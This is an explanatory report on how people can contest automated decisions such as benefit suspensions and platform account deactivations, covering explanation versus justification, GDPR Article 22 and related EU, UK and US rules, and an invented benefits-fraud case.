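# Human review and decision-support tools for contesting automated decisions

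## What it means to contest an automated decision

Contesting an automated decision means claiming that a decision software made about a person is wrong or unjustified, and asking the organisation responsible to change it. Banks use software to refuse loans, benefits agencies use it to suspend payments, and online platforms use it to close accounts. People disputed decisions like these through complaints, internal reviews and courts long before computers made them. When software makes the decision, though, nobody in the organisation may have looked at the case, and staff may be unable to explain how the software arrived at its output.

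In this report, the *affected person* is the person the decision is about. The *deploying organisation* uses the software and answers for its decisions. A *challenge* is the affected person's claim that the decision is wrong or unjustified and should change. An *automated decision* is one that software produces with no human involvement, or with human involvement in name only. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) points out that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which somebody may follow or ignore. But if a clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, the decisions are in fact automated.

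There is less agreement on what the ability to contest a decision means. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to a public consultation on Australia's AI ethics framework, which had made "contestability" a principle in its own right. The companies, academics and public bodies that wrote the submissions did not agree on the nature of contestability, but they did agree that it protects individuals and calls for much the same processes as disputing a human decision.

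### An invented case: Ms A.'s benefit

In this invented example, a benefits agency scores each claimant with a fraud model and suspends payment when the score passes a threshold of 0.60. Ms A. scores 0.71, so the agency suspends her benefit. Her former partner has moved out, but the address register still lists the partner at her home, and that entry pushes her score over the threshold.

The agency makes 100,000 suspensions a year. It does not know that 10,000 of them are wrong. It receives 2,600 challenges, 800 of them from people it wrongly suspended, such as Ms A.

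| | Challenged | Did not challenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly suspended | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Rightly suspended | 1,800 | 88,200 | 90,000 |
| Total | 2,600 | 97,400 | 100,000 |

The agency can see only the bottom row. People who were wrongly suspended challenge more often than people who were correctly suspended (8% against 2%), but about 69% of challenges still come from the second group because it is so much larger. Even if the agency decided all 2,600 challenges correctly, it would fix 800 errors and leave 9,200 uncorrected.

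### Explanation and justification

Suppose a bank's software refuses a 68-year-old man a ten-year loan, and the bank tells him that his age counted against him. This is an *explanation*, an account of how the decision came about. Even if it accurately describes what the software did, he can't tell from it whether his age should have counted. A *justification* would give him reasons why the decision is acceptable under a rule or norm independent of the software, such as a lending rule, lawful where he lives, against loans that run past a borrower's 75th birthday. If there is no such rule, or the law forbids it, the explanation may still be accurate, but the refusal is unjustified.

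Technical explanations often take the form of a sum. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a credit applicant with an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a model's output among its inputs, starts from the model's average output, here 0.4. It adds 0.3 for the defaults and 0.2 for the low income, then subtracts 0.1 for the stable job. The resulting estimated default risk of 0.8 exceeds the bank's limit, so the bank refuses. Even if every number is right, the applicant could still ask who set the limit and why they set it there. To answer, the bank has to refer to something other than the model. In the example, it cites a credit policy meant to keep borrowers from taking on risks they cannot bear, with a threshold based on regulatory guidelines as well as statistics.

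Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, make the same distinction using the philosophy of action, which separates the reasons that actually move someone to act (motivating reasons) from the reasons that make an act right (normative reasons). They imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donor organs that is sensible except that it marks patients down for driving a red sports car. Nobody would defend this algorithm, even though anyone can understand it. They also argue the converse, that a model can deserve trust when it is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. They compare this to paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades without fully understanding how it works.

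That converse holds better for a model as a whole than for one person's dispute with it. Suppose the rule behind Ms A.'s suspension is that the agency may stop a benefit when a claimant conceals a partner who lives with her. The rule may be sound, but she cannot learn what went wrong by reading it. She needs an explanation showing that the register entry raised her score before she can point out that the entry is out of date. She can then use the rule to show why the error matters.

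Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, researchers at the French computing institute Inria, hold that an explanation is descriptive and concerns only the system itself, while a justification is normative and needs an external reference such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues disagree. They see a justification as an attempt to win the recipient's reasoned agreement, and an outside norm as one of several ways to do so. They have a fair point in the case of Parcoursup, the French platform for university admissions. Its designers can show that it complies with the law, but rejected applicants with good school records mostly don't dispute its legality and instead believe that merit should have earned them a place.

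Yet one of their own examples counts against relying on persuasion. A company's software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and the company says it hires locally to support the local economy. That reason sounds public-spirited and could well persuade, but it hides discrimination against poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Whoever decides a challenge needs a test that doesn't depend on whether the recipient is convinced, so the outside rule is the safer requirement.

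Sources use the word "justification" differently. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses it only for the question of whether an organisation should be using a model at all, considering everyone it affects. In Ms A.'s case, the word concerns only the decision about her.

### Where the question came from

The phrase "explainable AI" goes back to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals on AI systems that people could understand and trust. Methods such as SHAP followed, and much of the field worked on describing how models reach their outputs. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, focused instead on justification. He argued that accountable decision-makers must justify their systems' outputs to the people they decide about, and asked which principles such a justification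 may appeal to.

Henin's publications follow a similar path within one doctoral project. They begin in 2019 with a general framework for explaining "black-box" models, whose inner workings nobody can readily inspect. By 2020 he and Le Métayer were writing about how to challenge decisions based on machine learning. Later writers keep returning to the argument of their paper *Beyond explainability* (2021). As Brandes (2026) summarises it in *Record Sufficiency*, explainability is not enough to make algorithmic decision systems legitimate, and the key requirements are that decisions be justifiable and contestable. Henin and Le Métayer also designed Algocate, a tool that produces evidence for and against a contested decision.

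*Let Me Take Over*, a later paper on human control of AI systems, similarly argues that defending a contested decision means showing it was both "correct and permissible", which takes more than explaining why the system made it. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiability serves contestability better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings does. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the point most precisely in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a bigger loan would have *raised* a rejected applicant's chances. One would expect the opposite, but she can infer only that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case. Her own refusal may still be correct.

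Freiesleben and colleagues think researchers neglected the subject for so long mainly because nobody had defined the problem precisely enough for technical work to start. They think it also mattered that the law differs from country to country and that organisations have little reason to give people evidence against their own decisions.

### Challenge and recourse

Technical researchers put far more effort into *recourse* than into contestation. Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time, such as "Raise your monthly income by 100 euros and you will get the loan." Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the two by the facts that the decision is supposed to track. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was correct because she would not have repaid the loan, and wants to become someone who would. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that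 she would have repaid the loan, and that the decision must therefore change without any change on her part.

For Ms A., the two can be hard to tell apart. The agency might advise her to correct the register and apply again. That could well restore her benefit from the new application onwards, but it would also treat the suspension as correct and leave her without the money she lost in between.

Huang and Grote add that recourse and challenge call for different information. Useful advice concerns things a person can change, such as getting another internship before applying for a job again, whereas a challenge is often based on things she cannot change. "You would have got an interview if you were three years younger" is worthless as advice but may be excellent grounds for a complaint. Recourse also assumes that the person and the organisation cooperate. In a challenge, the organisation may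 prefer that the error never comes to light, because it could lose trust or face liability.

They also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review, which must show a serious possibility of error, from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. Ms A.'s signed statement that her partner has left might be enough to start a review, but she may need proof of the partner's new address to get the suspension lifted. An organisation that requires the stronger evidence before starting a review will turn away people whose case a short inquiry would have confirmed.

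### Who looks at the case, and when

*Human involvement* means that a person takes part before the decision is made. If a caseworker had opened Ms A.'s file before the suspension, with the time and authority to stop it, that would have been human involvement. *Human intervention* means that a person reviews an automated decision after it is made, with the power to change it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the term in this sense. For certain automated decisions, it gives people the right "to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation responsible for the data. Some researchers use the term more broadly. Alfrink and colleagues, for example, want AI systems to be open to human intervention throughout their life, including during design.

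The *reviewer* is the person who decides a challenge inside the deploying organisation. An *appeal* is a further challenge to a body other than the one that decided first, such as a tribunal or a court. Everyday speech and many institutions don't distinguish between review and appeal. In France, applicants rejected by a university can write to the head of the course or the university's president, or go to a commission under the regional head of the education administration. Tajouri and colleagues call both routes appeals, but only the commission is outside the university. The commission handles around 23,000 cases a year.

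An outside body has less reason than an internal reviewer to protect the original decision, but Lyons and colleagues note that cost, delay and ignorance of their rights stop many people from going to court. For most people who challenge a decision, internal review is likely to be the only review they get.

### Three jobs for a justification system

A *justification system* is a tool that sets out or weighs reasons for and against a challenged decision. It can help the affected person, advise the reviewer, or rule on the challenge itself.

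A tool that helps Ms A. would show her which register entry raised her score, which rule the agency relied on, and what sort of document would show that the entry is out of date. Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, designed a similar interface to help social counsellors, who support people in her position, understand and contest a welfare fraud detection system. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, sketched another for people whom an Austrian employment agency planned to rate by employability. One of its sheets gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong classification could harm them. Kolářová and Schmude add the condition that institutions, rather than the people they govern, should be responsible for judging whether automated decisions are legitimate.

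A tool that advises the reviewer would show the register entry next to Ms A.'s documents and the text of the rule. It might also recommend an outcome, or it might leave the weighing to the reviewer.

A tool that decides challenges itself would lift or uphold the suspension without a reviewer. This is attractive when challenges pile up. A single French university department can receive between 500 and 1,000 requests a year from rejected applicants, and Tajouri and colleagues cite research showing that such numbers can lead universities to process requests automatically, with standard replies prepared in advance by legal and academic staff. Ms A.'s agency has 50 challenges a week to answer. But *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, lists among its questions for designers whether an algorithmic review would just repeat the original decision. In Ms A.'s case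 it would, if the tool consulted the same address register and treated its entry as final. Babic and colleagues leave open whether anyone should automate justifications at all.

How much a fault in the tool harms Ms A. depends on the tool's role. Suppose it misses her former partner's new tenancy agreement. If the tool is only helping her, she can attach the agreement herself. If it is advising a reviewer, he may notice the agreement if he reads the file and not just the advice. If the tool is making the decision, the suspension stands until she takes the matter to someone outside the agency.

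## Finding out what review the law requires

Whether Ms A.'s agency may let a tool settle her challenge depends on where she lives, what kind of organisation the agency is, and how it made the decision. To set up a review route, an organisation has to find out whether any rule covers the decision, whether a person must review it before it takes effect or only after someone objects, and what powers that person must have. Several of these rules were changing in late 2026, so the organisation also has to check when each one applies.

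### Which decisions the GDPR covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an organisation that makes such a decision breaks the law even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises.

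An organisation that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 of the GDPR requires only that that law contain suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions human intervention as one of these, but it isn't binding. Benefits agencies usually act under a statute, so a claimant in the EU may have to look in national legislation for a right to a human reviewer.

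The right to human review often depends on whether a decision was based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, a rejected applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

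National courts have also looked at what staff do in practice. EU Law Analysis (2021), an academic blog, covered early Dutch judgments on the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that employees had investigated suspected fraud before the company dismissed drivers, and so found that the dismissals were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the employees' role was little more than symbolic. The legal scholar Sümeyye Elif Biber cites the appeal rulings in a chapter arguing that automated decision-making needs meaningful human participation.

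### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came from a different complaint against Uber. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the complaint concerned the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and the automated deactivation of their accounts. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took over the investigation. It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and 290 million euros in July 2024 for the data transfers.

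On 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber a further 824,990,000 euros over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board summarises the findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated accounts when it detected signs of fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them when ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found that these decisions were fully automated and unlawful, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

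Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the fraud signals included unnecessary detours that raised the fare and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. Uber told him that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation for fraud. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the AP's findings. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company said that the policies had ended years ago and that it now offers human reviews and a chance to appeal.

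Parts of this defence would not help Uber even if they were true. A chance to object afterwards is a condition of using the contract and consent exceptions, but it does not make a decision lawful when no exception applies. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying the deactivations should have been "looked at first by a human being". A suspension can fall under Article 22 even if it is short, because a driver may need that week's earnings.

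Uber also called the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, as The Next Web noted in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the fine concerns. The GDPR caps fines of this kind at 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025, so the cap was about 1.78 billion euros, and the fine is 46% of that.

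Uber has appealed, and there is no final judgment. The decision is a regulator's reading of Article 22, and a court still has to settle whether software alone ever permanently removed a driver. Even so, an organisation that suspends people automatically would be unwise to rely on its complaints procedure for protection.

### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend the GDPR. According to PPC Land, the Commission's text would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also clarify that an organisation may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. That would make the contract exception easier to use. A company in Uber's position could argue that automatic suspension was necessary to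 run its service, without having to show that its staff could not have made the decision.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, seem unwilling to go that far. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi read an early Council draft as dropping the restructuring of Article 22, and welcomed this. A later draft restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own when White reported this in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The two must negotiate before anything becomes law, and until then the existing Article 22 applies.

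### The right to know why

The GDPR also entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained this phrase in a February 2025 ruling on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be.

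In Ms A.'s case, that would mean telling her that her score would have been below 0.60 without the register entry. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In April 2026 the AP opened a consultation on draft guidance about such explanations, including how specific they must be. It had just published a survey of Dutch residents, almost 40% of whom were unaware that they could ask for human intervention.

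### Platforms and the people who work through them

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms to remove content or to suspend or close accounts. Small companies are mostly exempt. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and reverse the decision without undue delay if a complaint gives sufficient grounds. It must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The rule has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it lets platforms automate the first decision, and it gives users the same right to complain if a human moderator made that decision.

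Drivers, couriers and others who find work through platforms have more rights under the Platform Work Directive of 2024. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Workers can also get an explanation of any decision an automated system made or supported, and can ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks.

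Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover a decision in which a person took a meaningful part, so the right to human intervention does not apply to it. The words "or supported" in the directive extend review to these decisions, so a driver can demand a review even if a manager made the decision with the software's help. The directive also has no exception for contracts or consent, so Uber could not rely on either to justify automatic suspension.

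Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does so, the directive normally gives people there no rights against a private company, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline still depends mainly on the GDPR.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Its high-risk uses include public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for benefits or withdraw them, most credit scoring, and many uses in employment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. These people must also be able to stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

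Article 14 concerns oversight of a system in general and gives Ms A. no right to have anyone reopen her case. It also doesn't apply yet. The AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the Act's Chapter III duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone systems, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review gives the previous date as 2 August 2026 and lists credit assessment and employment among the uses affected.

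Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets someone seriously affected by a decision require the organisation to explain what part a high-risk AI system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. This right covers decisions in which a person took part, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover. But Article 86 does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision.

The date when Article 86 of the AI Act began to apply is open to dispute. The article is in Chapter IX, which the AI Omnibus did not postpone, and on the Act's general timetable it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, which the Omnibus did postpone. An organisation that receives a request under Article 86 before December 2027 can therefore argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. Answering anyway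 is safer, particularly as the GDPR may already require much of the same information.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. These lift the general prohibition, so an organisation may now make significant decisions by automated means alone, with tighter limits when it uses sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards for every such decision, including those that a statute authorises. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

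Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, updated its draft guidance on these rules in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), spot checks cannot replace human intervention because the affected person does not start them.

The guidance is more detailed than the statute about the reviewer. The ICO expects the organisation to choose someone with the training to understand the system's limitations and the authority to change the decision. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and consider any new evidence from the affected person. The organisation should record how the reviewer reached a conclusion, and look for faults in the system if reviewers keep changing its decisions. It must respond to a request within one month,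 or three if the request is complex or the person has made several.

In this draft, the ICO says organisations "should" do most of these things. The points it says they "must" observe include the deadline and the need for a genuine possibility of change. An agency that wanted to do the minimum could argue about a reviewer's training, but not about whether the reviewer had the power to lift a suspension.

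### The United States

The US has no general federal right to human review of automated decisions. For public benefits, the nearest equivalent is the Constitution's guarantee that government will not take a person's property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City could not stop welfare payments without first offering the recipient a hearing. The recipient must be told the reasons and have a chance to present evidence and confront adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the original decision, and must base the ruling only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing.

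Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require such a hearing before the government stopped disability benefits. It set out a balancing test that courts still use. They weigh the person's interest against the government's, including the cost of extra procedure. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce errors and how many errors further safeguards would prevent. The Court thought disability benefits differed from welfare because recipients did not have to be poor to get them and because the decisions rested mainly on medical documents.

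The test applies fairly easily to software. A high error rate and a claimant's dependence on the money each strengthen the case for a hearing before payments stop. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the plaintiffs claimed that a Michigan agency had used an automated system to accuse them of fraud and had then taken their wages and tax refunds without proper notice or a hearing. The Michigan Supreme Court held that they could sue the state for damages under the due process clause of the state constitution.

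States have begun to write rules on automated decisions by businesses. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that provided for appeals with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, people can ask for meaningful human review of an adverse decision, but only to the extent commercially reasonable. Companies with many customers and thin margins can readily use that limit to argue for providing less review.

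California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. People can opt out of such decisions, but a business generally does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result. The regulations do not cover government agencies, so they would not help someone in Ms A.'s position.

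### How far a tool may advise the reviewer

None of these laws bans reviewers from using software or specifies how much help from it is too much. The table lists what each law rules out and what remains uncertain.

| Rule | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (contract or consent) | Refusing a person's request for human intervention | How much weight the reviewer may give a tool's advice |
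| UK GDPR, Article 22C | A review with no real possibility of change | Whether a tool may recommend an outcome |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Deciding complaints solely by automated means | Whether staff must read every complaint or may supervise in bulk |
| Platform Work Directive | Software suspending a worker's account by itself | How closely the person deciding may follow the software |
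| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems whose output an overseer cannot disregard or reverse | How often overseers should depart from the output |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Relying on material from outside the hearing | Whether a tool may summarise evidence that the claimant has seen |
| California regulations | Using an appeal without a human reviewer to avoid offering an opt-out | How independent the reviewer's analysis must be |

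The SCHUFA judgment gives the best indication of how far EU law lets a reviewer rely on a tool. It concerned a first decision, but its reasoning applies equally well to a review. If a reviewer almost always follows a tool's recommendations to uphold suspensions, the reviewer "draws strongly" on the tool, much as the banks drew on SCHUFA's score, and the review could itself count as an automated decision. Agreement alone wouldn't prove this, because a reviewer who studies each file may often agree with a good tool. The answer would depend on whether the reviewer had the time, evidence and authority to reach a different conclusion, and whether the files contain reasons other than the tool's.

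The AP similarly argued, in draft guidance released for consultation in March 2025, that human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use that authority when warranted. This would still allow a tool to advise reviewers, but would forbid a manager from penalising them each time they depart from its advice.

The AI Act's exemptions also suggest that legislators worry less about software that prepares a file than about software that judges a person. A system in a high-risk field can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment that a person then makes. Software that puts Ms A.'s documents in date order after collecting them would probably qualify. Software that profiles people never does, so a tool that scored how credible her challenge was would stay in the high-risk category. The exemption determines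 which duties apply to the tool, but it does not settle whether a review is lawful.

### Ms A.'s suspension under UK law

Suppose Ms A.'s agency is in the UK. The suspension was solely automated, because nobody opened her file before the payment stopped, and losing a benefit is plainly significant, so Article 22C applies. The agency was allowed to automate the decision provided it did not rely on sensitive data. It should check this, because a register entry that names her partner might reveal her sexual orientation.

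When the agency writes to Ms A. about the suspension, it should tell her that a fraud score led to it and which factors raised the score. The ICO also wants people to know whether data from another organisation influenced the decision. If a separate body keeps the address register, the agency should name the register as a source, which is the fact she needs. The agency should also tell her in the same letter how to object.

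She replies with a signed statement and her former partner's new tenancy agreement. The agency now has a month to respond. If each of the 2,600 challenges it receives a year took the full month, it would have about 217 open at any time. Her reviewer must be able to lift the suspension, and should look at the tenancy agreement as well as the register.

The agency could give him a tool that shows the tenancy agreement, the register entry and the text of the rule side by side. A tool that also recommends an outcome is riskier but not clearly unlawful, as long as he can and does reach his own view. Letting the tool reject her challenge on its own would break Article 22C if she had asked for human review. The agency has more freedom to let a tool lift suspensions automatically, because Article 22C requires human review only when someone asks for it, and someone whose payments have resumed has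 little reason to ask.

Article 22C does not require the agency to keep paying her while it considers the challenge. She could go a month without the benefit, or three if the agency extends the deadline, whereas under *Goldberg* a welfare recipient could have had a hearing before the money stopped. Any faster relief would have to come from benefits law, which has its own reconsideration and appeal processes.

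The agency might instead have a caseworker examine each file before suspending any benefit. If the caseworker were meaningfully involved, the decision would no longer be solely automated and Article 22C would not apply. Ms A. might well have kept her benefit under this arrangement, since an attentive caseworker could have telephoned her. But if the caseworker had made the same mistake as the software, Ms A. would have had no right to a review under Article 22C.

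## Setting the grounds of challenge and keeping the evidence

Ms A. has a right to a review, but she still has to give the reviewer a reason to lift the suspension. The *ground of challenge* is the kind of fault she alleges. She might say that the agency used a wrong fact, ignored a relevant one, misapplied its rule, or applied a rule that nobody should accept. Each ground requires different evidence, and the agency holds most of it. If the agency waits for a challenge before deciding what to store, the evidence may already be gone.

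### What makes a decision contestable

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the organisation's own aims. Ms A.'s agency aims to suspend people who conceal a partner, so a suspension is *normatively contestable* if the person did not conceal one. The agency can't observe concealment directly, so it estimates the probability of fraud from facts such as address records and suspends people when the estimate is above 0.60. A suspension is *epistemically contestable* if the true probability, given the correct facts, is not above 0.60.

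Let x be the true facts about a person and x̃ the facts on file. Let p be the true probability of fraud given a set of facts, and p̂ the model's estimate of it. The agency suspends when p̂(x̃) is above 0.60. The suspension is epistemically contestable when p(x) is 0.60 or less. Either a bad estimate or bad data can cause such a suspension.

A decision can be factually wrong but justified by the available evidence. For example, a claimant may be innocent even though everything anyone could find out about her points to fraud. Her suspension is then a mistake, but she has little evidence to show a reviewer.

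Two weaker faults concern people who resemble Ms A. A decision is *somewhere contestable* if the model would make an unwarranted decision about some person, real or hypothetical, whose facts are close to hers. The model is *somewhere inaccurate* if its estimate for such a person is wrong, even if the error is too small to change the decision. Most models have faults like these, so they aren't sufficient reason for a reviewer to change the decision about Ms A.

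### Why common explanations prove little

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three popular ways of explaining a model's output:

- A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision.
- *LIME* tests many slight variations of a person's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Each weight shows which way an input pushes the score for people like her.
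- *Anchors* finds a short rule that nearly always leads the model to the same decision for similar people, such as "the register lists a partner whom the claimant has not declared".

People can contest a decision by checking these explanations against common sense. The earlier example, in which a bigger loan would have improved an applicant's chances, comes from a model that Freiesleben and colleagues trained on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. The model refused this person a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382, and LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. The refusal may still be right even though these explanations conflict with common sense.

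A toy example, adapted from theirs, shows how. Suppose a bank lends to people whose chance of repaying is above 0.5, and its model mistakenly doubles every chance below that. An applicant with a true chance of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. A very similar applicant, with a true chance of 0.26, gets an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. The first applicant can fairly complain that the bank treated two similar people differently, but the bank's mistake was lending to the second.

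Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when any of the three methods conflicts with common sense, the conflict shows at most that there is an error somewhere nearby. Even this holds only if common sense is right, and sometimes it isn't. For example, a lender may refuse a 17-year-old and accept an otherwise identical 18-year-old because only the older one can legally take out the loan.

Counterfactuals are more useful for finding errors than for proving them. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them partly to help people find errors, noting that someone who doesn't know which data influenced a decision may have to check tens of thousands of items. If a counterfactual identifies the register entry, Ms A. knows where to look, but she still needs other evidence, such as the tenancy agreement, to show that the entry is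 false.

The explanation could lead her to challenge the wrong thing. Counterfactual methods usually look for the smallest change that alters the outcome. If a slight change in her reported working hours would also have brought her score below 0.60, the agency's letter might mention only that, and she might never learn about the register. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals, which would reduce this risk.

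### Wrong inputs

Ms A.'s best ground for challenging the decision is wrong data. Suppose she proves that her former partner moved out before the suspension, and her score falls from 0.71 to 0.38 when the agency corrects the entry and reruns the same software. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a result should overturn the decision, assuming the model is right about the corrected facts. To reject that assumption, the agency would have to question the model it uses to suspend people.

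She has to show both that the entry was wrong and that it changed the outcome. If her corrected score had been 0.64, the agency should still have fixed the entry, but the suspension would not have been overturned on this ground.

To find out whether an error matters, she needs *what-if access*, the ability to submit alternative inputs and see what score the model would give. Wachter and colleagues mention an early version, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale's 2014 proposal to let consumers enter "hypothetical alterations" to their credit histories. Freiesleben and colleagues would let the affected person choose the inputs, but only a limited set of relevant ones.

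Limiting queries makes sense because, without a limit, a competitor might reconstruct a company's model, and a fraudster might look for answers that keep the score low. But the agency can't reasonably use these risks to refuse Ms A., who needs only one query, with the register entry removed. Agency staff could run it for her.

### Facts the model leaves out

A model uses only the inputs its designers chose. In a different version of the case, the partner still lives with Ms A., but she told the agency so in a letter. The model has no input for letters. The register would be correct, and 0.71 might be a fair estimate from the model's inputs. The letter should still end the suspension, because she did not conceal her partner.

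Freiesleben and colleagues define *overruling evidence* as a further fact that, added to the others, would change the decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which holds that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that, if the model estimates probabilities perfectly, extra facts never increase the expected number of wrong decisions.

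The proof as stated works only when the threshold is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.60, extra evidence can produce more errors. Suppose 122 of 200 claimants, or 61%, are committing fraud. An agency that knows only this suspends all 200 and is wrong about 78 of them. New evidence then divides the claimants into two groups of 100, with 63 fraudulent claims in the first and 59 in the second. The agency now suspends only the first group, so it wrongly suspends 37 people and misses 59 frauds, a total of 96 errors.

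The new evidence may still have been worth having, because wrongful suspensions fell from 78 to 37. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense if the agency regards a wrongful suspension as one and a half times as bad as a missed fraud. With that weighting, total harm falls slightly, from 117 to 114.5, so the case for hearing new evidence holds if we count the harm errors do and not just their number.

The agency has no model that takes the letter into account, so it can't calculate a new score. Ms A. has to explain why the letter matters, and somebody has to judge whether she is right. A tool that handled challenges by rerunning the original model could correct the register entry but would miss the letter.

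### Disagreement among equally good models

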